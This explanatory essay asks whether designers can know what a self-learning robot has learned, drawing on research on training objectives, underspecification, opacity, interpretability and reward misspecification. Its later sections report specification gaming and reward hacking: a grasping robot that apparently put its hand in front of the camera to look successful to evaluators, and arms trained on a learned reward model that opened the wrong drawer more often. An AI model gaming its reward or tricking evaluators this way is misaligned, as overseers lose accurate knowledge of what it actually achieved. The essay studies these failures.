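# Can designers know what a self-learning robot is thinking?

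## What does the designer of a self-learning robot actually design?

A self-learning robot is a machine that acts in the physical world and whose behaviour comes mostly from training rather than hand-written rules. Its designers choose a body, sensors and a neural network, which is a large mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. They also supply examples for the robot to copy or an environment to practise in, and choose a score that measures how well it is doing. A computer then adjusts the numbers repeatedly until the score is good. This usually happens before the robot is put to use, though some researchers study robots that keep learning one task after another.

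Such robots already do fairly complicated things. *$\pi_{0.5}$* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes a household robot from the company Physical Intelligence that cleaned kitchens and bedrooms in homes absent from its training data, working for 10 to 15 minutes at a time without rules written for those rooms. The engineers can explain in great detail how they trained the network, but it doesn't follow that they can say what the robot is thinking as it reaches for a plate. To see why, it helps to separate the parts of the robot that people write from the parts that training produces.

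### One arm and one tin of soup

A simulated robot arm is positioned over a table of groceries. Somebody types "pick up the alphabet soup and place it in the basket", and the arm does it. The task is one of 130 in LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks on which researchers train and compare robot-controlling networks. *Dynamic Mixture of Progressive Parameter-Efficient Expert Library for Lifelong Robot Learning* (2025) lists the instruction with nine others that differ only in the item, such as ketchup or orange juice. Engineers run the same kind of network on real arms.

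People wrote much of this. For *LIBERO*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) took sentence templates from a large collection of annotated videos of human activity and filled them with objects available in the simulator. For each task, they specified the objects and their starting positions, and wrote the goal as a logical formula. For the soup, the formula amounts to In(soup, basket), and the simulation stops when it becomes true. Human experts then steered the arm through every task 50 times with a three-dimensional mouse, and the team kept the recordings as demonstrations.

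Next comes the network. The soup-moving policies of interest here are mostly vision-language-action models: networks that take in camera images and a written instruction and put out robot movements. (A policy is the learned function that turns what the robot senses, and any instruction, into its next action.) The designer decides the architecture, meaning how many layers of computation the network has, how they connect, and how images, words and joint positions enter as numbers. The designer also decides the training objective, the score by which training judges behaviour. Black and colleagues give the usual one for these models:

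$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(a_{t:t+H},\,o_t,\,\ell)\sim\mathcal{D}}\; \log \pi_\theta(a_{t:t+H}\mid o_t,\ell)$$

Here $o_t$ consists of the camera images and joint positions the robot senses at time $t$, $\ell$ is the instruction, and $a_{t:t+H}$ is the short run of movements that came next in the demonstration. $\mathcal{D}$ is the whole collection of demonstrations, and $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, with $\theta$ standing for all its adjustable numbers. The goal is to find the values of $\theta$ that make the demonstrated movements as probable as possible, given what the robot sensed and the instruction.

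That formula does not include the statement that the soup is in the basket, which is the only exact expression of what anybody wanted. Liu and colleagues call copying the demonstrator a "surrogate objective", and they turned to it because learning is hard when a reward arrives only once the whole task is complete. That statement still influences training indirectly, since the demonstrations are successful ones, and it is used afterwards to judge whether the robot passed. But training itself scores movements. Other robots learn by trial and error from a reward, and their designers write the reward instead of supplying demonstrations.

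The last thing people write is the learning algorithm, the rule a computer follows to adjust the network's weights towards a better score. The weights are the numbers that determine the network's behaviour. After writing the algorithm, the designers mostly wait while training sets the weights, and through them the policy, without an engineer picking any particular value.

Designers may not even create the model they start from. Black and colleagues started with the weights of a model already trained on images and text from the web, then trained it on robot data. In the first phase of that training, 97.6% of the examples came from sources other than mobile robots doing household chores, including other kinds of robot, laboratory tasks, captioned pictures, and questions and answers. The team chose this mixture on purpose, and their tests indicate that it helped the robot cope with new homes.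 It also means that a robot that hangs up towels has learned from a lot of material unrelated to that task.

Designers have all of a robot's weights, but that isn't enough to know what it is thinking. One reason is the number of weights. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) examines models with between 80 million and 7 billion weights. Reading the largest one aloud at a number per second would take about 220 years, and the reader still wouldn't know what the model had learned. Another reason is that a single weight has no meaning by itself, unlike a line of an ordinary program such as "stop if the motor current is too high". Its effect depends on the other weights and on what the camera sees.

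The network also computes numbers called activations as it handles each input. The weights are fixed once training stops, but activations change with every camera frame. *Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model* (Srivastava and Aqlan, 2026) studies OpenVLA, in which each layer produces 4,096 activations at the position used to predict the next movement. A designer can record all of these too, but would still have to find out whether any of them represent the basket, which ones do, and whether they represent the basket itself or the patch of table where it usually sits.

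Grant and colleagues describe a trained policy that puts the soup in the basket as the demonstrations showed, but puts it on the floor after someone moves the basket five centimetres to the left.

### What "thinking" means here

A robot's "thinking" here means the computation that runs between what it senses and what it does, together with whatever that computation represents about the world. People use the word in the same functional sense when they say that a chess computer is thinking about its move. This use does not imply that the robot is conscious or feels anything.

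A learned goal is the outcome that a trained system's behaviour is organised to bring about, whether or not anyone intended it. It can differ from the instruction the system is given. Srivastava and Aqlan gave prohibitions such as "do not put the bowl on the stove" to a simulated robot arm controlled by OpenVLA, and recorded which task it completed. The arm completed no task in 25 of 120 runs and did the forbidden one in the other 95 (79%). None of the instructions in OpenVLA's last round of training contained a "not", which probably explains much of this result. Still, in those 95 runs the arm competently carried out the opposite of the operator's goal.

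Some policies may have no learned goal. If an arm repeats the same sweep through the air whatever is on the table, it has something more like a habit, and asking what it is trying to achieve is a mistake. Designers therefore need to find out whether a given robot has a goal, rather than assume one through their choice of words.

An internal category is a group of situations that the network treats alike, whether or not the group matches a human concept. The designers of the soup robot have a category "basket", and the word is in the instruction. The network might have a category that covers baskets wherever they stand, or it might equally have one that covers a certain view of the table with something pale near the right edge. Both could produce the same movements during training, so the score would not show which one the network had.

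The designer's problem is an example of opacity. A system is opaque to someone who cannot follow its relevant workings, even with access to its parts. Opacity depends on the person and their purpose. A network may be opaque to its owner but less so to a specialist with good instruments, and the specialist may understand how it closes the gripper without understanding how it picks the tin.

### A robot with a written plan

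Many robots are not like this. Grant and colleagues contrast their networks with traditional robotics, where engineers can inspect the models of motion and control because engineers built them. A small machine called R5 shows that this makes a difference, but a limited one.

R5 is a low-cost tracked rover that moves around a pen looking for people. Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2016), in *What Does the Robot Think?*, wrote its plan by hand as six "drives", each with a priority and a condition that triggers it. Every behaviour therefore has a rule, and somebody can give the reason for it. The sleep drive shuts the robot down temporarily to save its battery. Its priority rises slowly with time, and it can take effect only near an obstacle, so that the robot doesn't stop in the middle of the floor where someone might trip on it. Another drive stops the robot and signals for help if its motors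 draw too much current. A third makes it scan ahead whenever it moves. A fourth makes it look for body heat and, on finding some, start a routine of movements and coloured lights to get the person to walk about in front of the sensor. A fifth makes it back away from close obstacles, and the lowest-priority drive makes it roam.

The team tested whether seeing the plan helps people understand the robot. They divided 45 participants into two groups, matched as closely as possible for things like gender and programming experience, and sent each person a video, about five minutes long, of a researcher interacting with R5. One group of 22 saw only the video, while the other 23 also saw a diagram of the plan in which each drive lit up as it took control. Afterwards everyone answered questions about what the robot was doing and why. The researchers discarded one written question that proved ambiguous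 and marked the answers to the other three from 0 to 2, for a total out of 6.

People who saw only the video averaged 1.86. Those who also saw the plan averaged 3.39, a difference that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.0065). The first group were mostly graduates in professional jobs, but their guesses were often far off. Wortham recalls in *What's that robot thinking?*, his account for general readers, that several people were sure the robot meant to throw something into a bucket in the pen. Others wondered whether it was going to complete an abstract picture on the wall.

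Seeing the plan also made people more inclined to say that the robot was thinking: 65% of them did, against 36% of those who saw only the video. The researchers had expected the plan to have the opposite effect. Ratings of the robot's intelligence barely changed (2.74 against 2.64 out of 5). The finding about thinking is tentative, because it is right at the conventional threshold for significance (p = 0.050) and the whole study was a pilot that used a video instead of a live robot. The result about understanding is stronger, but a score of 3.39 out of 6 is still not high, and some viewers with technical degrees watched the drives light up and still concluded that R5 was building a map of the room.

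Designers can understand a robot more easily than viewers can, but the difference is smaller than one might expect. *Robot transparency*, a later chapter by Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson, notes that designers have difficulty decoding the behaviour of their own robots just by watching them. With R5 this is only a nuisance, because the designer can always go back to the plan.

The display could light up "sleep" because someone had named the six drives before the robot ever moved. A soup-moving network contains no such list, and if it has anything that acts as a drive, a researcher has to discover and name it. The $\pi_{0.5}$ robot is a partial exception. It first produces a few words for its next step, such as "pick up the plate", and then computes movements from those words and what it senses. The words are useful to a person standing nearby, but they don't show how the network tells a plate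 from a lid, or what it will do when the plate isn't where plates usually are.

### An old argument about whose ideas they are

People were arguing about this before there was a working computer. In the 1840s Ada Lovelace wrote a memoir on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. She said the engine "has no pretensions to originate anything" and "can do whatever we know how to order it to perform."

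If a machine can do *only* what we know how to order it to do, as Ada Lovelace is often said to have claimed, the designer's problem disappears. Somebody knew how to order whatever the robot does, and can tell the rest of us what it is doing. Alan Turing, the mathematician who did much to found computer science, pointed out that Lovelace's sentence does not contain the word "only". He also agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that she was describing the machines she had evidence about. She had not proved that no machine could learn.

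Turing replied in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) that machines very often surprised him, mostly because he had been careless in working out what they would do. He expected critics to attribute this surprise to him rather than to the machine, but he thought their objection rested on a mistaken assumption that a mind that has a fact before it also has all the consequences of that fact. People who assume this conclude that whoever wrote a machine's instructions must already know what will result from them. But a person can write down the rules of chess without knowing everything that follows from them.

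Turing also gave an example of how little one can learn from outside. On the Manchester computer he had set up a small program, using 1,000 units of storage, that answered any sixteen-figure number with another number within two seconds. He defied anyone to work out from its replies how it would answer a number they hadn't tried. Turing himself could have consulted the program, but the designer of a soup robot has the whole "program" available as weights and very little idea how to read it.

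When Turing was deciding which machines his argument should cover, he wanted to allow for one "whose manner of operation cannot be satisfactorily described by its constructors" because they had built it by largely experimental methods. He then narrowed the discussion to digital computers, because he feared a looser definition would include a human being grown from a single cell. He returned to the idea in another form at the end of his paper. He thought writing an adult mind by hand would take too long, so he proposed writing a child's mind and educating it. He supposed that a child's brain was rather like a new notebook, with little mechanism and a lot of blank sheets. An experimenter would try one child machine, see how well it learned, and then try another, doing more quickly what evolution does by natural selection.

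The teacher would use rewards and punishments, but Turing noticed that these carry little information. If the teacher has no other way to communicate, the pupil can learn no more from the teacher than the number of rewards and punishments allows. Turing also wanted a language for giving orders, and the written instructions given to a modern robot arm are something like this.

Turing also addressed how a machine can change its own rules if those rules describe everything it will ever do. He answered that some rules stay fixed while more modest ones, which hold only temporarily, change. Training today works in much the same way, with a fixed learning algorithm and changing weights. The teacher loses track of the rules that change. Turing expected the teacher to be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside" much of the time, though still able to predict the machine's behaviour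 to some extent. He contrasted this with ordinary computing, where the aim is to have a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment. Given that difference, he found the "only" version of Lovelace's claim strange.

Ten years later the disagreement resumed over a machine that did learn. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), had been looking at an IBM program that played checkers. As Wiener (1960) describes it in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, such a program gives a numerical weighting to factors like the value of the pieces and their mobility. From time to time it stops playing, reviews the record of past games, works out which weighting would have best fitted the wins, and continues with that weighting. After 10 to 20 hours, the IBM program could beat the person who had programmed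 it.

Wiener thought this refuted the saying that nothing comes out of a machine which nobody put in. He granted that the factors might be fixed, but said the tactics and the weighting were original. He argued that this kind of learning deprives the designer of an effective understanding of how the machine reaches its conclusions and of what "the real tactical intentions" of its operations may be. He allowed that people might eventually understand any machine they make, but worried that a machine much faster than its makers could finish the job, and do the damage, before they understood what it was doing. He imagined a machine that had learned to fight from war games and won a nominal victory on points, but sacrificed everything its country cared about because the scoring rules had left those things out.

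Arthur Samuel, who wrote IBM's checkers program, answered Wiener in the same journal, *Science*, that September. *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*, on Today in Science History, reproduces an abridged passage in which he wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". The intentions it seems to show are the programmer's, or else "subsidiary intentions" that follow from the programmer's by rules the programmer laid down. Samuel held that anyone who thinks otherwise must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion. He didn't soften much later. Commenting on Wiener's earlier paper *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, he called it level-headed on the whole, in contrast to the 1960 article.

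Samuel had a good case. He had supplied the factors, the aim of winning and the method of adjustment, so if his program came to value mobility more than he did, that preference still derived from what he had supplied. Calling it the machine's own intention only makes it mysterious. But even if Samuel was right about all of this, the designer is still in the position Wiener described. A designer can write the rules that produce an intention without knowing what that intention is, just as someone can choose every premise of a long calculation without knowing its result.

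The disagreement is harder to settle for the soup arm than for checkers. The checkers programmer chose the factors and could read off the weight each ended up with, but nobody gave the arm a list of factors. Suppose the arm learned to carry the tin to a certain spot on the table, whether or not the basket was there. No one on the team wanted that. Samuel might call it a malfunction, but nothing broke. Turing distinguished faults in the machinery from wrong conclusions reached by machinery in perfect order, and this would be the second kind. Samuel might instead call it a subsidiary intention, derived from the demonstrations by a rule that people wrote. It would then be the designers' intention in his sense, and they would have to run experiments to find out that they had it.

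## Why does knowing the training procedure not reveal what was learned?

The most important rule a programmer gives a learning robot fits on a single line, and engineers understand it well. But it only describes how to change the robot's weights, not what the weights will do together once training ends. Even if a machine's intentions all follow from its programmer's rules, as Samuel thought, engineers can't tell from this rule alone what the robot has learned.

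### The rule that changes the weights

Most training today uses some version of gradient descent. The computer starts from a set of weights, which may be random or may come from an earlier model, and then repeats four operations many thousands of times:

1. It runs the network on a small batch of training examples.
2. It computes the loss, a single number that grows as the network's outputs get further from the target outputs.
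3. For each weight, it works out how quickly the loss would rise if that weight alone went up slightly. The full list of these rates is the gradient.
4. It moves every weight a small distance in whichever direction lowers the loss.

As a formula, the last operation is

$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} - \eta\,\nabla L(w_{\text{old}})$$

where $w$ stands for all the weights, $L$ for the loss and $\nabla L$ for its gradient. The step size $\eta$ is a small positive number that the designer picks. For the soup arm, the loss is the objective from the previous section with a minus sign in front, so lowering it makes the demonstrated movements more probable.

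An engineer can explain every change that this rule makes. If one weight went up by 0.00002 at step 900, it did so because raising it lowered the loss on that batch of examples, given the other weights at the time. But the same explanation applies to every other weight at every other step, so it doesn't help anyone find out whether the arm has learned about baskets.

### Two cues that always occur together

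The difficulty arises even in a network with only two weights. Such a network could control whether a robot reaches for an object. The first input, $x_1$, is 1 if the object has the right colour and 0 otherwise. The second, $x_2$, is 1 if the object is in the right position and 0 otherwise. The output is $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, where 1 means "reach" and 0 means "leave it".

During training the tin always has the right colour and always stands in the right position. Every input is therefore (1,1), and the target is 1. The loss is

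$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(w_1 + w_2 - 1)^2$$

and its gradient has two equal parts:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_1} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_2} = w_1 + w_2 - 1$$

Both weights receive the same gradient, so every step adds the same amount to each and the difference between them never changes. Only their sum changes, moving towards 1. With a step size of 0.1, weights that start at (0,0) go to (0.1,0.1), then (0.18,0.18), and eventually settle at (0.5,0.5). Weights that start unequal settle at a different pair that also sums to 1.

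| Starting weights | Final weights | Output with both cues | Output with colour only | Output with position only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0.8, 0) | (0.9, 0.1) | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| (0, 0.8) | (0.1, 0.9) | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

All three networks had the same architecture, training data, loss and learning rule, and all three fit the data perfectly. Their gradients are zero, so more training on the same examples would not change them. But if someone moves the tin so that only its colour is right, one network reaches for it, another leaves it alone and the third favours neither action.

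The objective does not determine the solution here, because any two weights that add up to 1 meet it perfectly. The designer can narrow the choice. Adding one example with colour only and a target of 1 would lead training to (1,0) from any start. But to think of that example, someone must first notice that colour and position always went together, which is harder with camera images because they contain far more than two cues. A penalty on large weights, called weight decay, would gradually erase the difference between the two weights and bring all three networks close to (0.5,0.5). This gives a definite answer, but nobody asked for a network that relies equally on colour and position.

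The example makes the problem look too easy in one respect, because anyone can tell what these networks learned by looking at their weights. The network with weights (0.9, 0.1) goes by colour. The soup arm may have billions of weights, and none of them is labelled "colour".

### Equal scores and different behaviour

Researchers call this problem underspecification. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) uses the term for any training process that can produce many different models with about equally good scores on held-out data. Held-out data are examples that the designers keep out of training and use as a test. They usually come from the same source as the training examples, so they contain the same coincidences. If the tin was always in the right place in one set, it will be in the other too.

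One of their demonstrations closely resembles the two-cue network. A standard model of an epidemic has a number $\beta$ for how fast the disease spreads and a number $D$ for how many days a person stays infectious. Early on, infections grow at a daily rate of about $\beta - 1/D$, so early case counts determine only that difference. A disease with $\beta = 0.6$ and $D = 2$ and one with $\beta = 0.15$ and $D = 20$ both grow by about 10% a day, but the model implies that about 1.5% of the population would be infected at the peak of the first and about 30% at the peak of the second. D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model to simulated early data by gradient descent. The value of $D$ at which they started the fitting determined the forecast, and forecasts that matched the early data equally well could differ by orders of magnitude at the peak.

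They found something similar with real genetic data. Some genetic variants nearly always occur together, so a model that predicts eye pressure can use any one of them in place of the others. The team built 1,000 models that differed in which of these variants they used. All did about equally well on British participants, but their performance varied much more on participants the researchers classed as "non-British", and a model's score in one group was only weakly related to its score in the other (a correlation of 0.135). The models were linear and anyone could look up their weights, so being able to read a model isn't always enough to tell whether it uses the right cue.

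The same thing happened in large neural networks. The team trained 50 copies of an image classifier called ResNet-50 and varied only the random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training. On the standard test, the copies averaged 75.9% correct, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the pictures, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, and the standard scores gave little indication of which copies would do best. The effect varied with the type of change to the pictures, and on brightened ones the standard deviation was only 0.3 points. A larger classifier trained on many more images also showed the problem, most strongly on pictures with altered contrast.

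They came closest to testing which cue a network had learned in their experiment with BERT, an early language model. They trained five copies with different random seeds, then gave each copy 20 separate rounds of further training on judging how similar two sentences are. All 100 resulting models agreed well with human judges, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90. For many professions, the researchers then checked whether the models rated a sentence such as "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or "a woman is walking". The designers had not chosen how much any model would rely on gender, and the models differed. In some, the ratings tracked the real share of women in each profession fairly closely (a correlation of 0.7), while in others the link was much weaker (0.3).

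These systems are old, and none of them moved a robot, but the results show that surprising behaviour can arise without a mistake in the training data. Sometimes the data do contain a mistake. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious spots. A designer who studies the data carefully might foresee this fault, and would expect every copy of the classifier to have it. But when two cues fit the data equally well, studying the data can reveal that the classifier could learn to use either, but not which one a particular copy learned to use.

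### Two kinds of opacity

The two-cue network is easy to read, but its training history is harder to recover. Weights of (0.9,0.1) could have started at (0.8,0), (0.3,−0.5) or (2,1.2). Søgaard (2024), in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, distinguishes two kinds of understanding a designer might lack. A network is training-opaque if experts who inspect it cannot say how its weights came from its training data, and inference-opaque if they cannot say why its inputs lead to its outputs.

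He compares these to two ways a doctor might justify a cancer diagnosis. The doctor could explain it by the case at hand, pointing to a patch on the X-ray that looks like a tumour, or by past experience, saying that the symptoms match those of earlier patients who had cancer. A designer would like to know both what a robot is responding to now and which demonstrations made it respond that way.

Søgaard looks for the source of each kind of opacity by taking a simple, transparent model and adding one property at a time. A small decision tree is a set of nested "if" statements that anybody can follow. With a million statements it becomes inference-opaque, although a statistician could still calculate any one of them from the data. He concludes that size is enough to cause inference-opacity. Training-opacity arises instead because networks learn from small batches in a particular order. Even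 a network with two weights is training-opaque if nobody recorded that order.

The order matters because each example's influence depends on the state of the network when the example arrives. The two-cue network shows how this works. Suppose the designer adds the colour-only example and uses a step size of 0.5, starting from (0,0):

- If the example with both cues comes first, the weights go to (0.5,0.5), and the colour-only example then takes them to (0.75,0.5).
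- If the colour-only example comes first, the weights go to (0.5,0), and the example with both cues then takes them to (0.75,0.25).

The data are the same, but the weight on position is twice as large in one order as in the other. The example with both cues moved each weight by 0.5 when it came first and by 0.25 when it came second, because by then the network was already half right. Repeated passes would bring both versions to (1,0), the only perfect solution. But a large network generally has many perfect or nearly perfect solutions, so the early differences can persist. Søgaard notes that two networks with different random starts will learn from different examples even if they see the same data in the same order.

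Søgaard's view that size explains inference-opacity is more open to dispute. Many people would say that networks are hard to read because nobody gave their internal parts a meaning. Søgaard replies that scientists routinely invent compound quantities, such as mass (volume times density), and people cope with them well enough. He thinks a unit inside a network becomes a problem only when it combines too many things for a person to keep in mind. For current language models, the practical result is much the same on either view. A 2026 post on the academic blog Crooked Timber points out that neither users nor engineers can survey the steps behind a model's output in real time, and it is far from obvious that they could always do so afterwards.

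### Would it help to run the training again?

A designer might reply that training-opacity is just poor record-keeping. If they saved the starting weights, the order of the examples and the program, they could repeat the training and get the same weights, as long as the hardware did its arithmetic in exactly the same way. Søgaard accepts much of this, writing that what led a network to its function is inaccessible without the training history "but not in its presence".

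With a good training record, the designer could also retrain the robot without one demonstration, keep everything else the same, and see whether it still goes to the right-hand side of the table. This would give evidence about where the habit came from, but only for that starting point and training order.

Rerunning the training removes training-opacity in principle, because the designer can then consult the whole history. In practice, that record, like the network itself, would be too large to survey. For a network with 7 billion weights and 100,000 batches, one change per weight per batch comes to 700 trillion changes. Søgaard's estimate is much higher because he also counts interactions between weights.

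Repeating the training exactly would produce the same weights, and they would be no easier to read than before. Søgaard argues that knowing how a network was trained and understanding its weights are separate problems. A random number generator has a tiny but nonzero chance of producing exactly the weights of a trained network without using any data. That network would have no training history, but it would be just as hard to read as the trained one. So a designer could know every detail of the training procedure, including the order of the examples, and rebuild the robot perfectly without knowing what it had learned.

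### A small circuit that nobody designed

Søgaard also proposes the bold hypothesis that no small model is inference-opaque. The experiment in Thompson (1997), *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, poses a difficulty for this hypothesis. Thompson wanted a circuit that could distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by outputting 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. He used a chip that software can rewire and restricted the circuit to a corner of 100 cells. The chip had no clock for timing the tones, and each cell reacted within a few nanoseconds, roughly 100,000 times faster than the signals. Many people thought a circuit with these constraints couldn't do the task.

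Thompson used a genetic algorithm, which improves a population of candidates by selection and mutation, rather than gradient descent. He began with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits, each a complete wiring plan for the corner. A computer loaded each plan onto the real chip, played five bursts of each tone and scored the plan by how far apart the average output voltages for the two tones were. The best plan passed unchanged into the next generation. The computer made the other 49 by combining and slightly altering earlier plans, choosing higher-scoring plans more often.

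None of the original 50 circuits could do the task. After 220 generations, the best one mostly copied its input to its output. By generation 1,400, the best circuit gave mostly high voltage for one tone and mostly low for the other, with very strange waveforms, and by about generation 4,100 it appeared perfect. The run took two or three weeks, while Thompson worked on a different project.

Thompson knew everything about the procedure and could print out all 1,800 bits of the result, but he still had to experiment on the circuit to find out how it worked. He froze cells at constant values to see which ones mattered, and found that the circuit needed only 32 of the 100. Some of those 32 had no chain of wires leading to the output. One of them didn't send its result anywhere, yet the circuit worked very badly when he froze that cell. Thompson suggested that such cells affected their neighbours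 through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling, but he did not establish which.

The circuit had also come to depend on its location on the chip and its temperature. When he loaded the same plan into a different part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%, though another 100 generations of evolution restored perfect performance. It worked across the roughly 10°C range in which it had evolved and began to make errors outside it.

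Thompson's explanation for the circuit's strangeness also applies to neural networks. Human engineers divide a system into parts and limit how the parts can affect each other, because otherwise they couldn't work out what the system would do. These limits also make the finished design readable. Thompson's score rewarded a difference between two voltages and didn't reward tidiness, so selection didn't favour circuits that people could follow. The loss used to train the soup arm doesn't reward tidiness either.

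This was one circuit from one run, and Søgaard could fairly answer that it was small only on paper, because its wiring diagram showed 32 working cells but left out electrical properties of the silicon that its behaviour depended on. That answer defends his hypothesis about size, but it offers little reassurance to someone building a physical machine.

### A network that researchers did decode

Researchers can sometimes find out what a network has learned by looking inside it. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out in detail how a small network did addition, and found that it used a method nobody had programmed into it.

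The task was addition modulo 113, which works like adding hours on a clock with 113 numbers. For example, 100 + 50 makes 150, which goes once around the clock and lands on 37. The team used a one-layer transformer, a very small version of the kind of network behind language models, with a little over 200,000 weights. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums and kept the rest for testing. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, with nothing to indicate that 5 comes after 4.

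Nanda and colleagues found that the trained network treats numbers as angles. It turns each input $a$ into the sine and cosine of $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$ and $k$ is a whole number that sets how many times the numbers 0 to 112 wrap around the circle. It does the same for $b$. It then combines the two using an identity familiar from school trigonometry:

$$\cos(A+B) = \cos A\cos B - \sin A\sin B$$

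Here $A = w_k a$ is the angle for the first number and $B = w_k b$ is the angle for the second. The step is equivalent to turning by one angle and then the other. Finally, for every possible answer $c$, the network computes $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, which reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the correct sum.

With $k = 1$ alone, an answer off by one would score 0.998, almost as much as the right one. The network therefore adds up waves for five values of $k$ (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), which reinforce each other at the correct answer and largely cancel elsewhere. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and an answer off by one about −2.

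The researchers tested their explanation by interfering with the network, since a plausible explanation can still be false. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the network's output raised the loss substantially. Removing everything except those five lowered the loss by 70%, which suggests that the rest was mostly noise. When the researchers deleted the ten directions in the network's activations that carry the sines and cosines of the five frequencies, the network did worse than random guessing. These results are strong evidence that the network works the way they described.

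Knowing the method also let Nanda and colleagues look back over the training. The network reached 100% on its training sums early on, but for a long time it did badly on sums it hadn't seen. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its test accuracy climbed to nearly 100%. Researchers call this late improvement "grokking". To see what led up to it, Nanda and colleagues measured how well the network would have done at each stage with only its five frequencies, and how well without them.

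They found that the network memorised the training sums during the first 1,400 passes. Between then and pass 9,400 it gradually built the trigonometric method, while the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat. After that, weight decay removed the memorised answers and the test score jumped. A designer watching only the losses would have seen almost no change for 8,000 passes, while the network was developing a completely different way of producing its answers.

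*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes this as a move from rote memorisation to "principled understanding". Whether or not "understanding" is the right word, the network learned a general method, and people could describe it. This complicates Søgaard's point about size. Nobody can keep 200,000 weights in mind, but these could be described briefly and almost completely. Søgaard treats the search for such descriptions as a trade-off between brevity and faithfulness, and here the researchers had to give up little of either.

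It helped Nanda and colleagues that the task had an exact answer, that they could test every possible input, and that the mathematics they needed already existed. No comparable formula exists for a robot task such as putting soup in a basket. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which extended the analysis to related operations, notes that the tools for taking waves apart are specific to modular addition. Nanda and colleagues say that their work took a lot of manual effort and that their measures apply only to small networks on one task.

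Even in this simple setting, the training remains harder to explain than its result. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) reports earlier findings that transformers can solve modular addition by either of two methods. The "Clock" resembles the way people read a clock face, while the "Pizza" is unfamiliar. Researchers could explain both methods, but the paper calls it an open problem to explain equally well how training produces them. Similarly, Nanda and colleagues could explain the jump in test accuracy after it happened, but had no general way to predict when it would happen.

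## How does what a robot learns depart from what its designer intended?

The network that Nanda and colleagues decoded learned to add, as they wanted, using a method they hadn't designed. In other cases, what a robot learns can differ from what its designer intended. The difference can arise when someone writes the objective, when training sets the weights, or when the robot keeps learning after its release.

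### A hand in front of the camera

Some intentions are hard to write down as a score. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) includes a reward that took its researchers two hours to write, for getting a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip. It amounts to

$$r = b\,(1 + 0.3h + 0.1v + 0.05s)$$

where $b$ is how fast the body rotates backwards, $h$ is its height, $s$ is how fast it slides backwards, and $v$ measures how hard the motors push the joints in the direction they are already moving. The formula has no term for landing. The robot did learn to flip, but much less elegantly than one that trained without any handwritten formula.

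For that second robot, a person watched pairs of short clips and chose whichever looked closer to a backflip. A program fitted a reward function to those choices, and the robot trained on it by trial and error. The program then selected new pairs for the person to compare, mostly those where its predictions were least certain. The backflip took about 900 choices and less than an hour of the person's time.

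The same method went wrong when the team wanted a robot to grasp objects. The robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, where it only appeared to be grasping it. The evaluators rewarded whatever looked like grasping from one camera angle, so training made this behavior more common. OpenAI calls this tricking the evaluators, though the robot need not have intended to deceive anyone. The team fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the evaluators judge depth.

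*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 first-hand accounts of surprising results from machine learning. In many of them, a system did what the task literally specified but not what its designers intended. The accounts show that this problem still occurs with methods newer than those of 2017, and Dharna and colleagues argue that today's large models can make it worse. They chose the cases for being surprising, so the collection can't show how often training goes wrong.

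### The wrong drawer

Engineers now often use another network to judge how well a robot does its task. A learned visual reward model scores the robot based on camera frames of its work and the written instruction. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a robot trains on such scores.

In their main task, a simulated arm has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 millimetres. The upper drawer is already partly open. The team trained a policy that sometimes managed this for a further 5,040 attempts, rewarding each attempt with the probability of success estimated by a reward model called Robometer. As a control, they trained copies of the starting policy in the same way, but took the reward from the simulator, which records exactly how far each drawer has moved. They trained five policies with each reward, then ran three from each group on a real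 Franka arm. In a "wrong drawer" failure, the arm pulls the upper drawer further out and doesn't complete the task.

| Policy | Success, simulated | Wrong drawer, simulated | Success, real arm | Wrong drawer, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer's score | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on the simulator's record | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |

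When Robometer supplied the reward, wrong-drawer failures rose by as much as successes did in simulation, and nearly tripled on the real arm. A designer who tracked only the success rate would have seen only the improvement. Wrong-drawer failures hardly changed when the reward came from the simulator's record instead. The two groups differed only in their reward, so the reward caused the difference. The size of the effect on the real arm is uncertain, since the 95% interval for the gap between the groups runs from about 4 to 25 percentage points.

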